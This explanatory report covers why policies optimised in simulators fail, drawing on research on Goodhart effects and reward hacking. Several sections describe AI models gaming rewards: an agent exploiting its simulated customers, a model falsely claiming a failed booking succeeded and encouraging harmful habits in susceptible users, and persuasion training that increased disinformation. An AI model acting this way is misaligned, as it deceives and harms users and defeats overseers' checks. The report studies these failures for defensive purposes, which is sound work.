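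As Ben-Haim points out, these distributions are hard to know. If a planner assumes that real values have a standard deviation of 1 when it is 0.5, they would expect the best-scoring of 10,000 policies to be worth 2.2 after shrinkage, when its real value would be 0.9. One remedy is to try a random sample of the policies on people and plot their real values against their simulated ones. The slope of the best-fitting line estimates k. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the planner's aim, since the method that best estimates the winner's value may not minimise regret.

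### When searching harder makes the result worse

Shrinkage by a constant factor works in this example because very large normal errors are extremely rare. They may be more common in a simulator. If simulated firms cannot move abroad, for instance, the few tax policies that would drive real firms out may get very high scores. Suppose an omission like this adds 10 points to the score of one candidate in 1,000 and nothing to its real value, while everything else stays as before.

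| Policies searched | Simulated value of the winner | Real value of the winner | Real value without the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

A search of 1,000 policies now gives a worse result than a search of 100. The larger search probably includes at least one policy that triggers the gap, and that policy scores highest whatever its real value. The real value of the chosen policy recovers slightly in a search of 10,000, because about ten candidates trigger the gap and the search picks the best-scoring of them. Halving the winning score of 12.1 would give a forecast of about 6 for a policy worth 1.1. The result is worse still if policies that trigger the gap also do harm, for example by driving out firms.

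*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses scores that are the sum of a goal and an error. It finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. But errors can also follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common. If the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores tend to mean lower real value. Epidemic simulators may well have errors of this kind, because infections multiply and a small mistake about transmission grows with them.

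Large errors are also more likely where the modeller has little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how even an accurate model can lead an optimiser to choose a worthless policy. Its first example works like a road toll of up to 100 pence. Revenue rises in proportion to the toll up to 99 pence, then falls to zero at 100 pence, when every driver takes another road. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all tolls, fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is less than 6% of the maximum revenue. But the line is highest at 100 pence, so an optimiser chooses that toll. The model predicts 99.5% of the maximum revenue there, but the real revenue is zero.

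Their second example doesn't depend on such a sudden collapse, which may be unusual. Suppose schooling helps refugees find work equally in cities A and B, and nearly all past refugees went to B. The records show that schooling helps in B but contain almost nothing about A. Analysts commonly use regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, to keep estimates stable when data are thin. Here the penalty leads the model to attribute half the benefit to schooling in general and half to schooling in city B. The model therefore predicts that a lack of schooling matters less in A, and an optimiser sends refugees with below-average schooling there. If each standard deviation of schooling raises the chance of work by 10 percentage points, the model predicts an average gain of 2 points from this policy, but the real gain is zero. Testing the policy with a second model, trained on separate data, does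 not reveal the mistake because the second model splits the benefit in the same way.

Bastani and colleagues also built a synthetic version of a real programme that assigns refugees to 43 places in the United States, designed so that no assignment could change the expected employment rate. The usual method, which scores the new assignment with a predictive model, still reported gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of real refugees. The published gains may still be real, but the usual method cannot show that they are, because it reported similar gains when none were possible. One of the teams behind those studies has since found gains with a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes.

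Researchers commonly evaluate a decision with the model that chose it, or with one of the same kind. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two scored the decision with a model of the same kind, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it. PolicySim's evaluation has the same weakness, because the simulated users who trained the policy also scored it.

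### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. One is regressional Goodhart, their name for the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise. A ministry that simulates 200 job-training schemes and funds the top scorer will probably get a good scheme whose forecast overstates its benefits.

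In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose a traffic simulator uses data on red lights lasting 30 to 90 seconds, and in that range longer reds on side streets always speed up the main road. An optimiser might choose five minutes, but real drivers start to go through a red light that lasts that long. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

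Causal Goodhart occurs when the planner's own action breaks the relationship the planner relied on. Children in homes with many books tend to read better, partly because parents who buy books also read to their children. A simulator that imitates data on these homes would predict a large benefit from posting books to every family. But having books would no longer mean that the parents had chosen to buy them, so the simulator would overstate the benefit.

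In adversarial Goodhart, the breakdown comes from people whose goals differ from the planner's. If a government pays firms for every new employee, simulated firms may respond by creating jobs, while real ones can also dismiss workers and rehire them. In the AI Economist, simulated taxpayers found a similar trick by shifting income between years.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional errors do not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The categories also overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, but they still help a team decide what to do next. Shrinkage corrects a regressional error, but the team needs data from a wider range of policies for an extremal error and an experiment for a causal one. For an adversarial error, the team can pay people to look for ways to beat the policy.

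### How errors build up over time

So far each policy has had a single error. Most policies act again and again, and a small mistake about what people do this month changes the situation they face next month. The simulation lemma, a standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning, limits how far such mistakes can add up:

gap between simulated and real value ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

As before, γ is the discount rate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the simulator predicts them correctly. The error ε is the total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next situation, which is the largest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of any event. If ε is 1% and the simulator predicts a 30% chance that a claimant will drop out this month, the real chance is between 29% and 31%.

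With γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, a policy's value is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. At each step, a simulator with a 1% error puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next situation. The value of that situation lies between 0 and 20, so the mistake changes the policy's estimated value by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, or 0.19 after discounting by one step. The same mistake can occur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 20, so the total gap is at most 0.19 × 20 = 3.8, nearly a fifth of the maximum value.

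The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case at every step. Suppose a support programme earns a reward of 1 for each month a claimant stays in it. Simulated claimants never leave, but real ones have a 1% chance each month of leaving for good. The simulated value is 20 and the real value is 16.8, a gap of 3.2. If those who leave instead have a 50% chance of returning each month, the error per step is still 1%, but the gap is only about 0.4 because the effects of the error no longer last.

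The lemma's bound depends heavily on the time horizon. With a 1% error and γ = 0.9, the gap is at most 9% of the maximum value. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 99%, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Errors in rewards matter far less than errors in predicting what happens next. At γ = 0.95, a reward error of 0.01 at every step adds at most 0.2 to the gap.

A planner also has to know that the 1% limit holds in every situation the new policy can bring about. Measuring the error under the old policy checks only the situations that policy produced. If the limit holds for every candidate policy, selection regret is at most twice the gap, or 7.6 here, because the errors for two policies can add up.

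### Why real value rises and then falls

During training, simulated and real value often both rise at first. Over-optimisation begins when the real value starts to fall while the simulated value keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a language model to score well with a learned copy of a "gold standard" scorer. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, and it fell less when the copy was larger or had more training data. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves, because models that can deliberately manipulate the score might behave differently.

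*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turn geometrically. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a flat-sided shape, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that raises the score fastest.

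In a simplified example, the staff of a job centre have six hours a day. Placing someone in a short-term job takes one hour, and placing them in a lasting job takes two. The government wants lasting jobs, but the simulator wrongly treats every job as lasting, so it gives every placement a value of 1.

| Stage | Short-term placements | Lasting placements | Simulated value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
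| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff have no time left | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| End of optimisation | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Best real policy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At first the staff have spare time, so the optimiser increases both kinds of placement and the real value rises. Once the staff are fully occupied, the only way to raise the score is to replace each lasting placement with two short-term ones. The simulator's error stays the same throughout, but it becomes harmful only when the optimiser reaches this limit and has to trade one kind of placement for the other. In a larger problem the optimiser meets many such limits and changes direction at each one, so the risk that the real value will fall grows as optimisation continues.

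Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong the rewards are by the angle θ between the true rewards and the ones used in training. Here the two sets of rewards are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the angle is 45 degrees. Their rule is to stop when

gain in simulated value / distance moved < sin θ × length of the training reward

The right-hand side is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1. The first stage gains 2 over a distance of 1.41, a rate of 1.41, which is above 1, so optimisation continues. The second stage would gain 2 over a distance of 4.47, a rate of 0.45, which is below 1, so the rule stops optimisation with two placements of each kind. This is the best point on the path, although a policy of three lasting placements would be better.

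Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Real value fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments, and the drop was less severe for agents trained to be short-sighted. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost, depending on the environment. In the job centre example, if every job really did last, stopping at 4 would forgo a third of the possible value of 6.

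The rule assumes that the simulator predicts correctly what happens next and is wrong only about rewards. If the simulator also gets people's behaviour wrong, the shape itself is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. The planner also needs an upper limit on θ, and evidence for that limit has to come from outside the simulator. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Karwowski and colleagues' rule doesn't require locating it, because the rule stops early enough for every angle up to the limit.

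### An agent that exploited its simulated customers

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a rise and fall of this kind with simulated people in *LOGIGEN*, a project from Baidu and Tsinghua University. They trained the language model Qwen-32B to handle requests such as changing a booking, while another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. They set the customer model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to 0.1 (nearly deterministic) in one run and 1.0 in the other.

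During training, the agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards than the agent with the more varied customer. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test that Zhou and colleagues used, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. In the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the same agent's score stayed high throughout. The score of the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent's.

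This is a clear case of simulator exploitation rather than specification gaming. The reward depended on how closely the database records matched the correct final version, so the agent could not earn it with a conversation that only sounded good. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasing that drew extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2. The results fit this explanation, but the scores alone are not enough to identify which habits the agent learned.

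GPT-4.1 is another simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would perform with people. The agent trained with the more varied customer may have learned habits that work on language models but not on people. The experiment also raises doubt about the project's headline result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, and testing with the same simulated customer used in training failed to reveal the problem in the low-temperature run.

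### Signs of exploitation in a training run

A team can look for the following signs while training is under way, before anyone tries the policy on people.

- The training score rises while the score in a second simulator levels off or falls. The second simulator should model people's behaviour differently, not just use new random numbers. If the team uses it to decide when to stop, the final estimate needs a third simulator, because the second has become part of the selection.
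- The policy increasingly brings about situations with few or no records. At regular intervals, the team can measure the share of simulated steps that fall outside the range of the calibration data.
- The score jumps after a long period of slow progress. The policy may have found a gap like the one worth 10 points in the earlier example. Someone should read the simulated histories from before and after the jump and check whether real people would behave that way.
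- Most of the gain depends on one guess. If the policy's advantage disappears when the team changes an assumed compliance rate from 80% to 70%, it rests on that assumption.
- The predicted gain is much larger than any comparable policy has achieved in a trial.
- The whole procedure reports a gain where none is possible. Following Bastani and colleagues' refugee experiment, a team can generate artificial records from a world in which no policy makes a difference, then calibrate, optimise and score as usual. Any gain it reports is false, and its size suggests how much of the real forecast to distrust.

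The team should save a copy of the policy at regular intervals during training. If one of these signs appears, the team can correct the simulator and restart from a copy saved before the problem began. A policy that has already learned to exploit an error may keep behaving the same way after the correction, especially if that behaviour doesn't lower its reward in the corrected simulator.

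## Setting the objective and recognising specification gaming

Even if simulated people respond to each policy exactly as real people would, the optimiser can still choose a harmful policy, because it maximises only what the objective measures. Someone has to notice that the score no longer reflects what the designers wanted, and change the objective.

### Three faults in an objective

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty objectives into three kinds. One of its examples is a city that wants short commutes and little hard acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions.

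- Wrong weights: the score counts both goals but gives acceleration too little weight.
- Wrong concept: the score uses average speed to stand for short commutes.
- Wrong scope: the city measures speed only on highways, so a policy can score well by pushing congestion onto local streets.

They then built nine faulty proxies in four existing simulators, covering traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they wrote down the intended objective, trained policies on the proxy, and scored the policies on both. A real planner cannot run this comparison, because anyone who could write down the intended objective would optimise it directly. They varied how well the policies could optimise by changing the number of adjustable parameters in the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

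| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the intended score fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
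| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Weights | No | – |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk in place of the patient's costs | Concept | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | – |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower intended score as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and wrong concepts in three out of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because protecting an underweighted goal still raises the score somewhat, whereas protecting a goal missing from the score does not.

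### Stopping cars to speed up traffic

The clearest failure took place on a simulated highway with an entry ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they could and slowing when they got too close to the car ahead. The policy controlled the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The proxy rewarded high average speed.

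Small networks learned to merge the self-driving cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Larger networks kept the self-driving cars stopped on the ramp, so their passengers never reached the highway. The average speed still rose, because cars on the highway no longer had to brake for merging cars.

A hypothetical example shows how average speed can improve while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, 2 are on the ramp, and each has 3 kilometres to travel. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 120 seconds. If the ramp cars wait for an hour, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. While all 22 cars are on the road, average speed is 20 × 30/22, or 27.3 metres per second, which is higher than 25. But the average commute is at least (20 × 100 + 2 × 3,600)/22 = 418 seconds, more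 than three times as long. A stopped car can lower average speed only so far, because its speed cannot fall below zero, but it keeps adding to the average commute for as long as it waits.

This failure doesn't depend on the simulator modelling drivers wrongly, since real traffic would also flow faster past a blocked ramp. Some of the Riverraid policies failed through simulator exploitation instead, scoring well by triggering a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

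### Leaving out political cost

The pandemic simulator used data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy received test results and could raise, lower or maintain restrictions, which had five stages. The intended objective balanced health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost.

Larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy score was high. But the strict rules came when the public could see few signs of an epidemic, and Pan and colleagues argue that this could provoke unrest.

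This example is more debatable than the blocked ramp. An epidemiologist might call it a success to keep hospitals quiet with few restrictions on average. It counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the intended objective, and others might give that cost less weight. The diabetes simulator raises the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's expected costs as the intended objective and health risk as the proxy, while later researchers swapped the two. Optimising either measure alone gave poor results on the other. An experiment can reveal this conflict, but people have to decide which measure matters more.

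### Why the usual checks miss the problem

A natural way to test a proxy is to check whether it correlates with the goal. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and intended scores early in training and when the proxy score was highest. In most cases it was strongly positive at both stages, even for proxies that led to bad policies. The exception was average speed on the merging highway, which had a negative correlation. But Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that even this proxy passes the test under a model of human driving, where higher average speeds did go with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so records of their driving contain little evidence about what happens when they do.

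Extrapolating from weaker policies does not work either. In the highway task, a team that tested only small networks would have seen cars merging sensibly and had no warning of what a larger network would do. Giving the policy finer control over acceleration also lowered the intended score, while the proxy score stayed roughly the same. In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the intended score fell slightly. In Riverraid, a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the intended score rose and then fell.

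These experiments date from 2022 and used small, purpose-built networks. Researchers have since used the same simulators to test remedies.

### Staying close to a familiar policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the intended reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse intended score than the base policy. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving into situations that are rare under the base policy:

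proxy score − λ × √χ²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² measures how much the frequencies of situations and actions have changed. Each pair of situation and action adds (new frequency − old frequency)²/old frequency. Suppose cars spend 1% of the time stopped on the ramp under the base policy and 20% under the new one. This adds 0.19²/0.01, or 3.6. Raising the time spent cruising from 40% to 59% is also a change of 19 percentage points, but it adds only 0.19²/0.4, or 0.09. The penalty is therefore heaviest for behaviour that is rare under the base policy, where there is little evidence about its effects.

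Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the improvement over the base policy:

gain in intended score ≥ (gain in proxy score − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

The proxy and intended gains are each measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a policy with χ² = 2 improves the intended score by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.41)/0.8, or about 0.19. At χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy also enters.

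A common alternative in training language models is to penalise differences from the base policy's actions. This can fail when small differences accumulate. In the diabetes simulator, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

The table gives intended scores, where higher is better. Those for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

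| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Optimised on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Best result with a penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Optimised on the intended objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three simulators. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and diabetes, but only 21% in the pandemic. The best pandemic policy is probably very different from the base policy, so a penalty that keeps the optimiser close to the base policy also keeps it away from the best options. These results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the intended score, so a planner without that score would probably do somewhat worse.

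### Preparing for the worst objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a chosen correlation with the proxy under the base policy, rather than relying on the proxy alone. For each candidate policy, they find the function in this set that gives it the lowest score, then train the policy to raise that score. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the intended objective.

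A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the level of restrictions, but that the weights are unknown. The worst-case weights show a planner where the policy is vulnerable. If most of the weight is on sudden changes in restrictions, for example, the planner should check how the policy handles them.

The planner has to choose the correlation without knowing the intended objective. Too low a value produces an overcautious policy, and too high a value gives little protection. The version with known features also lost some of its advantage when Liu, Sun and Zheng tested it on features missing from its list. A planner who forgot to include political cost cannot discover the omission by searching over possible weights for infections and restrictions.

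### Repairing the objective with feedback

People can sometimes recognise a bad result without being able to write a formula that rules it out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgements to correct a proxy. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current score.
2. Simulate histories under this policy and under a reference policy, such as one that copies real governments' pandemic decisions.
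3. Ask which history in each pair is better.
4. Learn a correction to the score that fits the answers, then start again.

If the proxy scores a history with an early lockdown above the reference history but the judge prefers the reference history, the method mainly lowers the score of the events in the lockdown history. Where the proxy and the judge agree, the method is designed to leave the score unchanged. It therefore keeps most of the designers' original objective, and it needs fewer comparisons than learning a new objective from scratch.

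Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and a small grid world. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including staying close to the reference policy. It also worked when the reference policy was poor, because a poor policy can still provide a useful contrast.

The judges, however, were simulated by a program that derived each preference from the intended objective and added some random noise. Its preferences could reflect political cost that a person might overlook in a 192-step pandemic history. A diabetes history has 5,760 steps, or 20 days at one reading every five minutes, and few people could reliably compare two of them. Optimising the repaired diabetes score for longer eventually made the results worse, so a repair that works at one level of optimisation may fail at a higher one.

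### Searching for loopholes in regulations

Governments also set objectives for other people through regulations, which reward some measurable conduct and penalise other conduct. A firm may find a way to collect the reward while defeating the regulation's purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained only to score well would find such loopholes.

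The SocioHack benchmark contains 72 simulated regulatory settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 use real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed, but without the amendments that closed them. Another 20 are synthetic and have planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same planted loopholes into invented worlds.

The model being trained receives the regulation and the scoring criteria and writes a plan in ordinary language. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences from written rules, and calculates an outcome score. The model being trained never has access to the list or the rules.

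The training reward depends on how a plan compares with others:

reward = eligibility + rank

A plan that breaks a current constraint gets nothing. A valid plan has an eligibility of 1 if it beats the best outcome score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. Its rank among the six plans in that round adds between 0 and 1. A plan that sets a new record and comes first earns 2, while a valid plan that sets no record and ranks in the middle earns about 1. After each round, the program adds a constraint against every successful loophole, so the model has to find another way to score.

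Liu, Mou and colleagues measured the percentage of amendments for which the model found the matching loophole. Each method could generate 60 plans per setting.

| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic settings | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| 60 plans in one batch, with no learning | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
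| Repeated prompting with the new constraints | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

Training raised the share for real regulations by 7.5 points over a single untrained batch, so the model could already find most of these loopholes before reinforcement learning. It may also have memorised some of them, since the loopholes and their amendments are public. In the invented worlds, where memorisation helps less, the trained model did worse than the untrained batch. Liu, Mou and colleagues suggest another reason for this difference, which is that real regulations contain many interacting loopholes, so a search that keeps adapting works better on them.

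Common safeguards did little. The model often refused when asked directly to find a loophole, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. When asked to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Making penalties 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but hardly changed the share of loopholes found.

### Gaming the rules or the simulator?

A plan could score well because it exploits a real gap in a regulation or because Gemini misjudges it. To tell these cases apart, Liu, Mou and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans written for identical prompts, in which one plan had earned points and the other had not. The policy model then predicted which plan the simulator would score higher, seeing each pair in both orders. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second,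 so it mostly picked whichever plan came first.

They take this as evidence that the model was not exploiting the simulator's preferences. The evidence is fairly weak, because a model can acquire a habit that earns rewards without being able to predict which plan will earn them. The customer-service agent in the LOGIGEN experiment could have learned in this way to use phrases that drew hints from its simulated customer. Scoring the same plans with a different simulator would test for exploitation more directly.

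Annotators accepted the simulator's translation of plans into actions in 89.8% of their judgements, and the language model that matched loopholes to amendments agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs. These human checks support the translation and the matching, but they do not show that the simulated consequences would occur.

### Auditing draft regulations

A ministry could run a similar search on a draft regulation and close the gaps before the regulation takes effect. In a setting about drug patents, the model's first discoveries matched a 2003 reform and then a 2013 court ruling. Later ones matched proposals that the US Congress has debated but not passed. The model had probably read about all three, so the matches are weak evidence of foresight.

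A draft regulation has no past amendments to check findings against. In the real regulations, 12.8% of the distinct plans matched no known amendment, and these could be new loopholes or errors. Every finding about a draft could likewise be either, so lawyers and people who know the industry would have to check each one. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since the best method missed 39% of the known loopholes. The search could also help people who want to exploit a regulation, so the ministry has a reason to keep unpatched findings confidential.

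The untrained batch suggests that an office that cannot train a model can start cheaply by asking an existing one for 60 high-scoring plans and having experts read them. Anyone drafting amendments should target what makes the loophole work. In longer runs, many automatically written constraints banned only a plan's wording, and the model found a more compliant-looking version of the same trick.

### Optimising messages for simulated audiences

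Companies and campaigns can use simulated people to make their messages more persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty personas played by GPT-4o-mini chose the version they preferred, and the model learned to write more like the winner. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the personas' comments.

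The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, as do the headline figures for elections. The trained model's share of wins exceeded 50% by 6.3 percentage points, which is not the same as a 6.3% growth in sales. The table pairs gains and harms from the same runs, all of which used text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
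|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by only three or four pitches among 1,024 products. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation, although the rate of encouraging unsafe behaviour rose from 0.98% to 1.37%. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a side effect of training.

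El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches from the original and trained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same share as in simulation. They chose between descriptions without spending money, but on this evidence the simulated buyers were good substitutes for real ones. More realistic simulated buyers would therefore not have prevented the false claims, since buyers cannot penalise a false claim they cannot check.

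### Targeting the users who are easiest to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In one test, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another test, users in therapy-like conversations described a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it when this earned good ratings.

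Most real users would not reward a model for encouraging their harmful habits, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 50 conversations from such a population has a 36% chance of containing no susceptible users (0.98⁵⁰).

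Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change, and in the 2% case the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking test, however, the trained model replaced the lie with a subtler tactic and began to talk users out of travelling.

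Language models produced all the ratings in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues designed some users to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that another of their settings was unrealistic because users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the model more highly. The results show what optimisation does if such users exist, but do not measure how common they are. The models are also old and small by current standards, though the same behaviour appeared in several sizes of Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters.

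### A procedure for setting the objective

Before writing a formula, the team should list everyone the policy will affect and what each of them could lose. For the highway, the list includes drivers on the ramp, people who live on side streets and anyone who breathes the exhaust. Next to each interest, the team records whether the score counts it, a fixed limit protects it, or neither. For each measure in the score, someone should try to describe a situation in which the measure improves while the goal suffers. Considering a car that never moves would have exposed the fault in average speed. When the team finds such a case, it should first look for a better measure, since a larger penalty may only delay the problem.

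The team then sets aside some measures that the optimiser never uses, such as the longest individual commute or the share of false claims in a sales pitch. It reports these by group as well as on average, because harm to 2% of users barely changes an average. As with a second simulator, a measure used to choose between policies cannot also serve as the final check, so the team should keep another in reserve.

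Extreme policies are worth examining even if nobody intends to adopt them. To produce them, the team can train the largest network its budget allows, for longer than it plans to train the final policy, and then read the simulated histories of the people who fared worst. It can repeat this with each weight in the score halved and doubled. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. These detectors can help the team decide which histories to read first, but they cannot show that a policy is safe.

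Finally, people the policy would affect should compare histories from the new policy with histories from current practice, without knowing which scored higher. The reviewers need to include those who would do worst, since drivers already on the highway might welcome a blocked ramp. They also need to see the full record. The simulated travellers gave good ratings to a model that had booked nothing, because nobody showed them the error message. If a reviewer raises an interest that is missing from the team's list, the team should add it and run the optimisation again.

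## Choosing policies that hold up across different simulators

Many teams can build several simulators that are wrong in different ways, even though few can build one they fully trust. If a policy scores well in all of them, its score is less likely to come from an error in one. The test that takes the least work is to run a finished policy in a simulator that wasn't used in its training.

### Testing the policy in other simulators

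Central banks have long faced this problem, because economists disagree about how an economy works. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, Levin and Williams (2003) compared three models of the US economy. Households and firms act on what they expect to happen in the forward-looking model, and on what has already happened in the backward-looking model. The mixed model combines the two.

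The policy is a rule for setting the short-term interest rate. Its score is a loss, which rises with fluctuations in inflation, output and the interest rate, so lower is better. The table gives the results for one choice of weights.

| Interest-rate rule | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible in each model | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Tuned to the forward-looking model | 10.0 | 28.8 | Infinite |
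| Tuned to the mixed model | 12.0 | 21.4 | 77.3 |
| Tuned to the backward-looking model | 14.4 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Best average over the three | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
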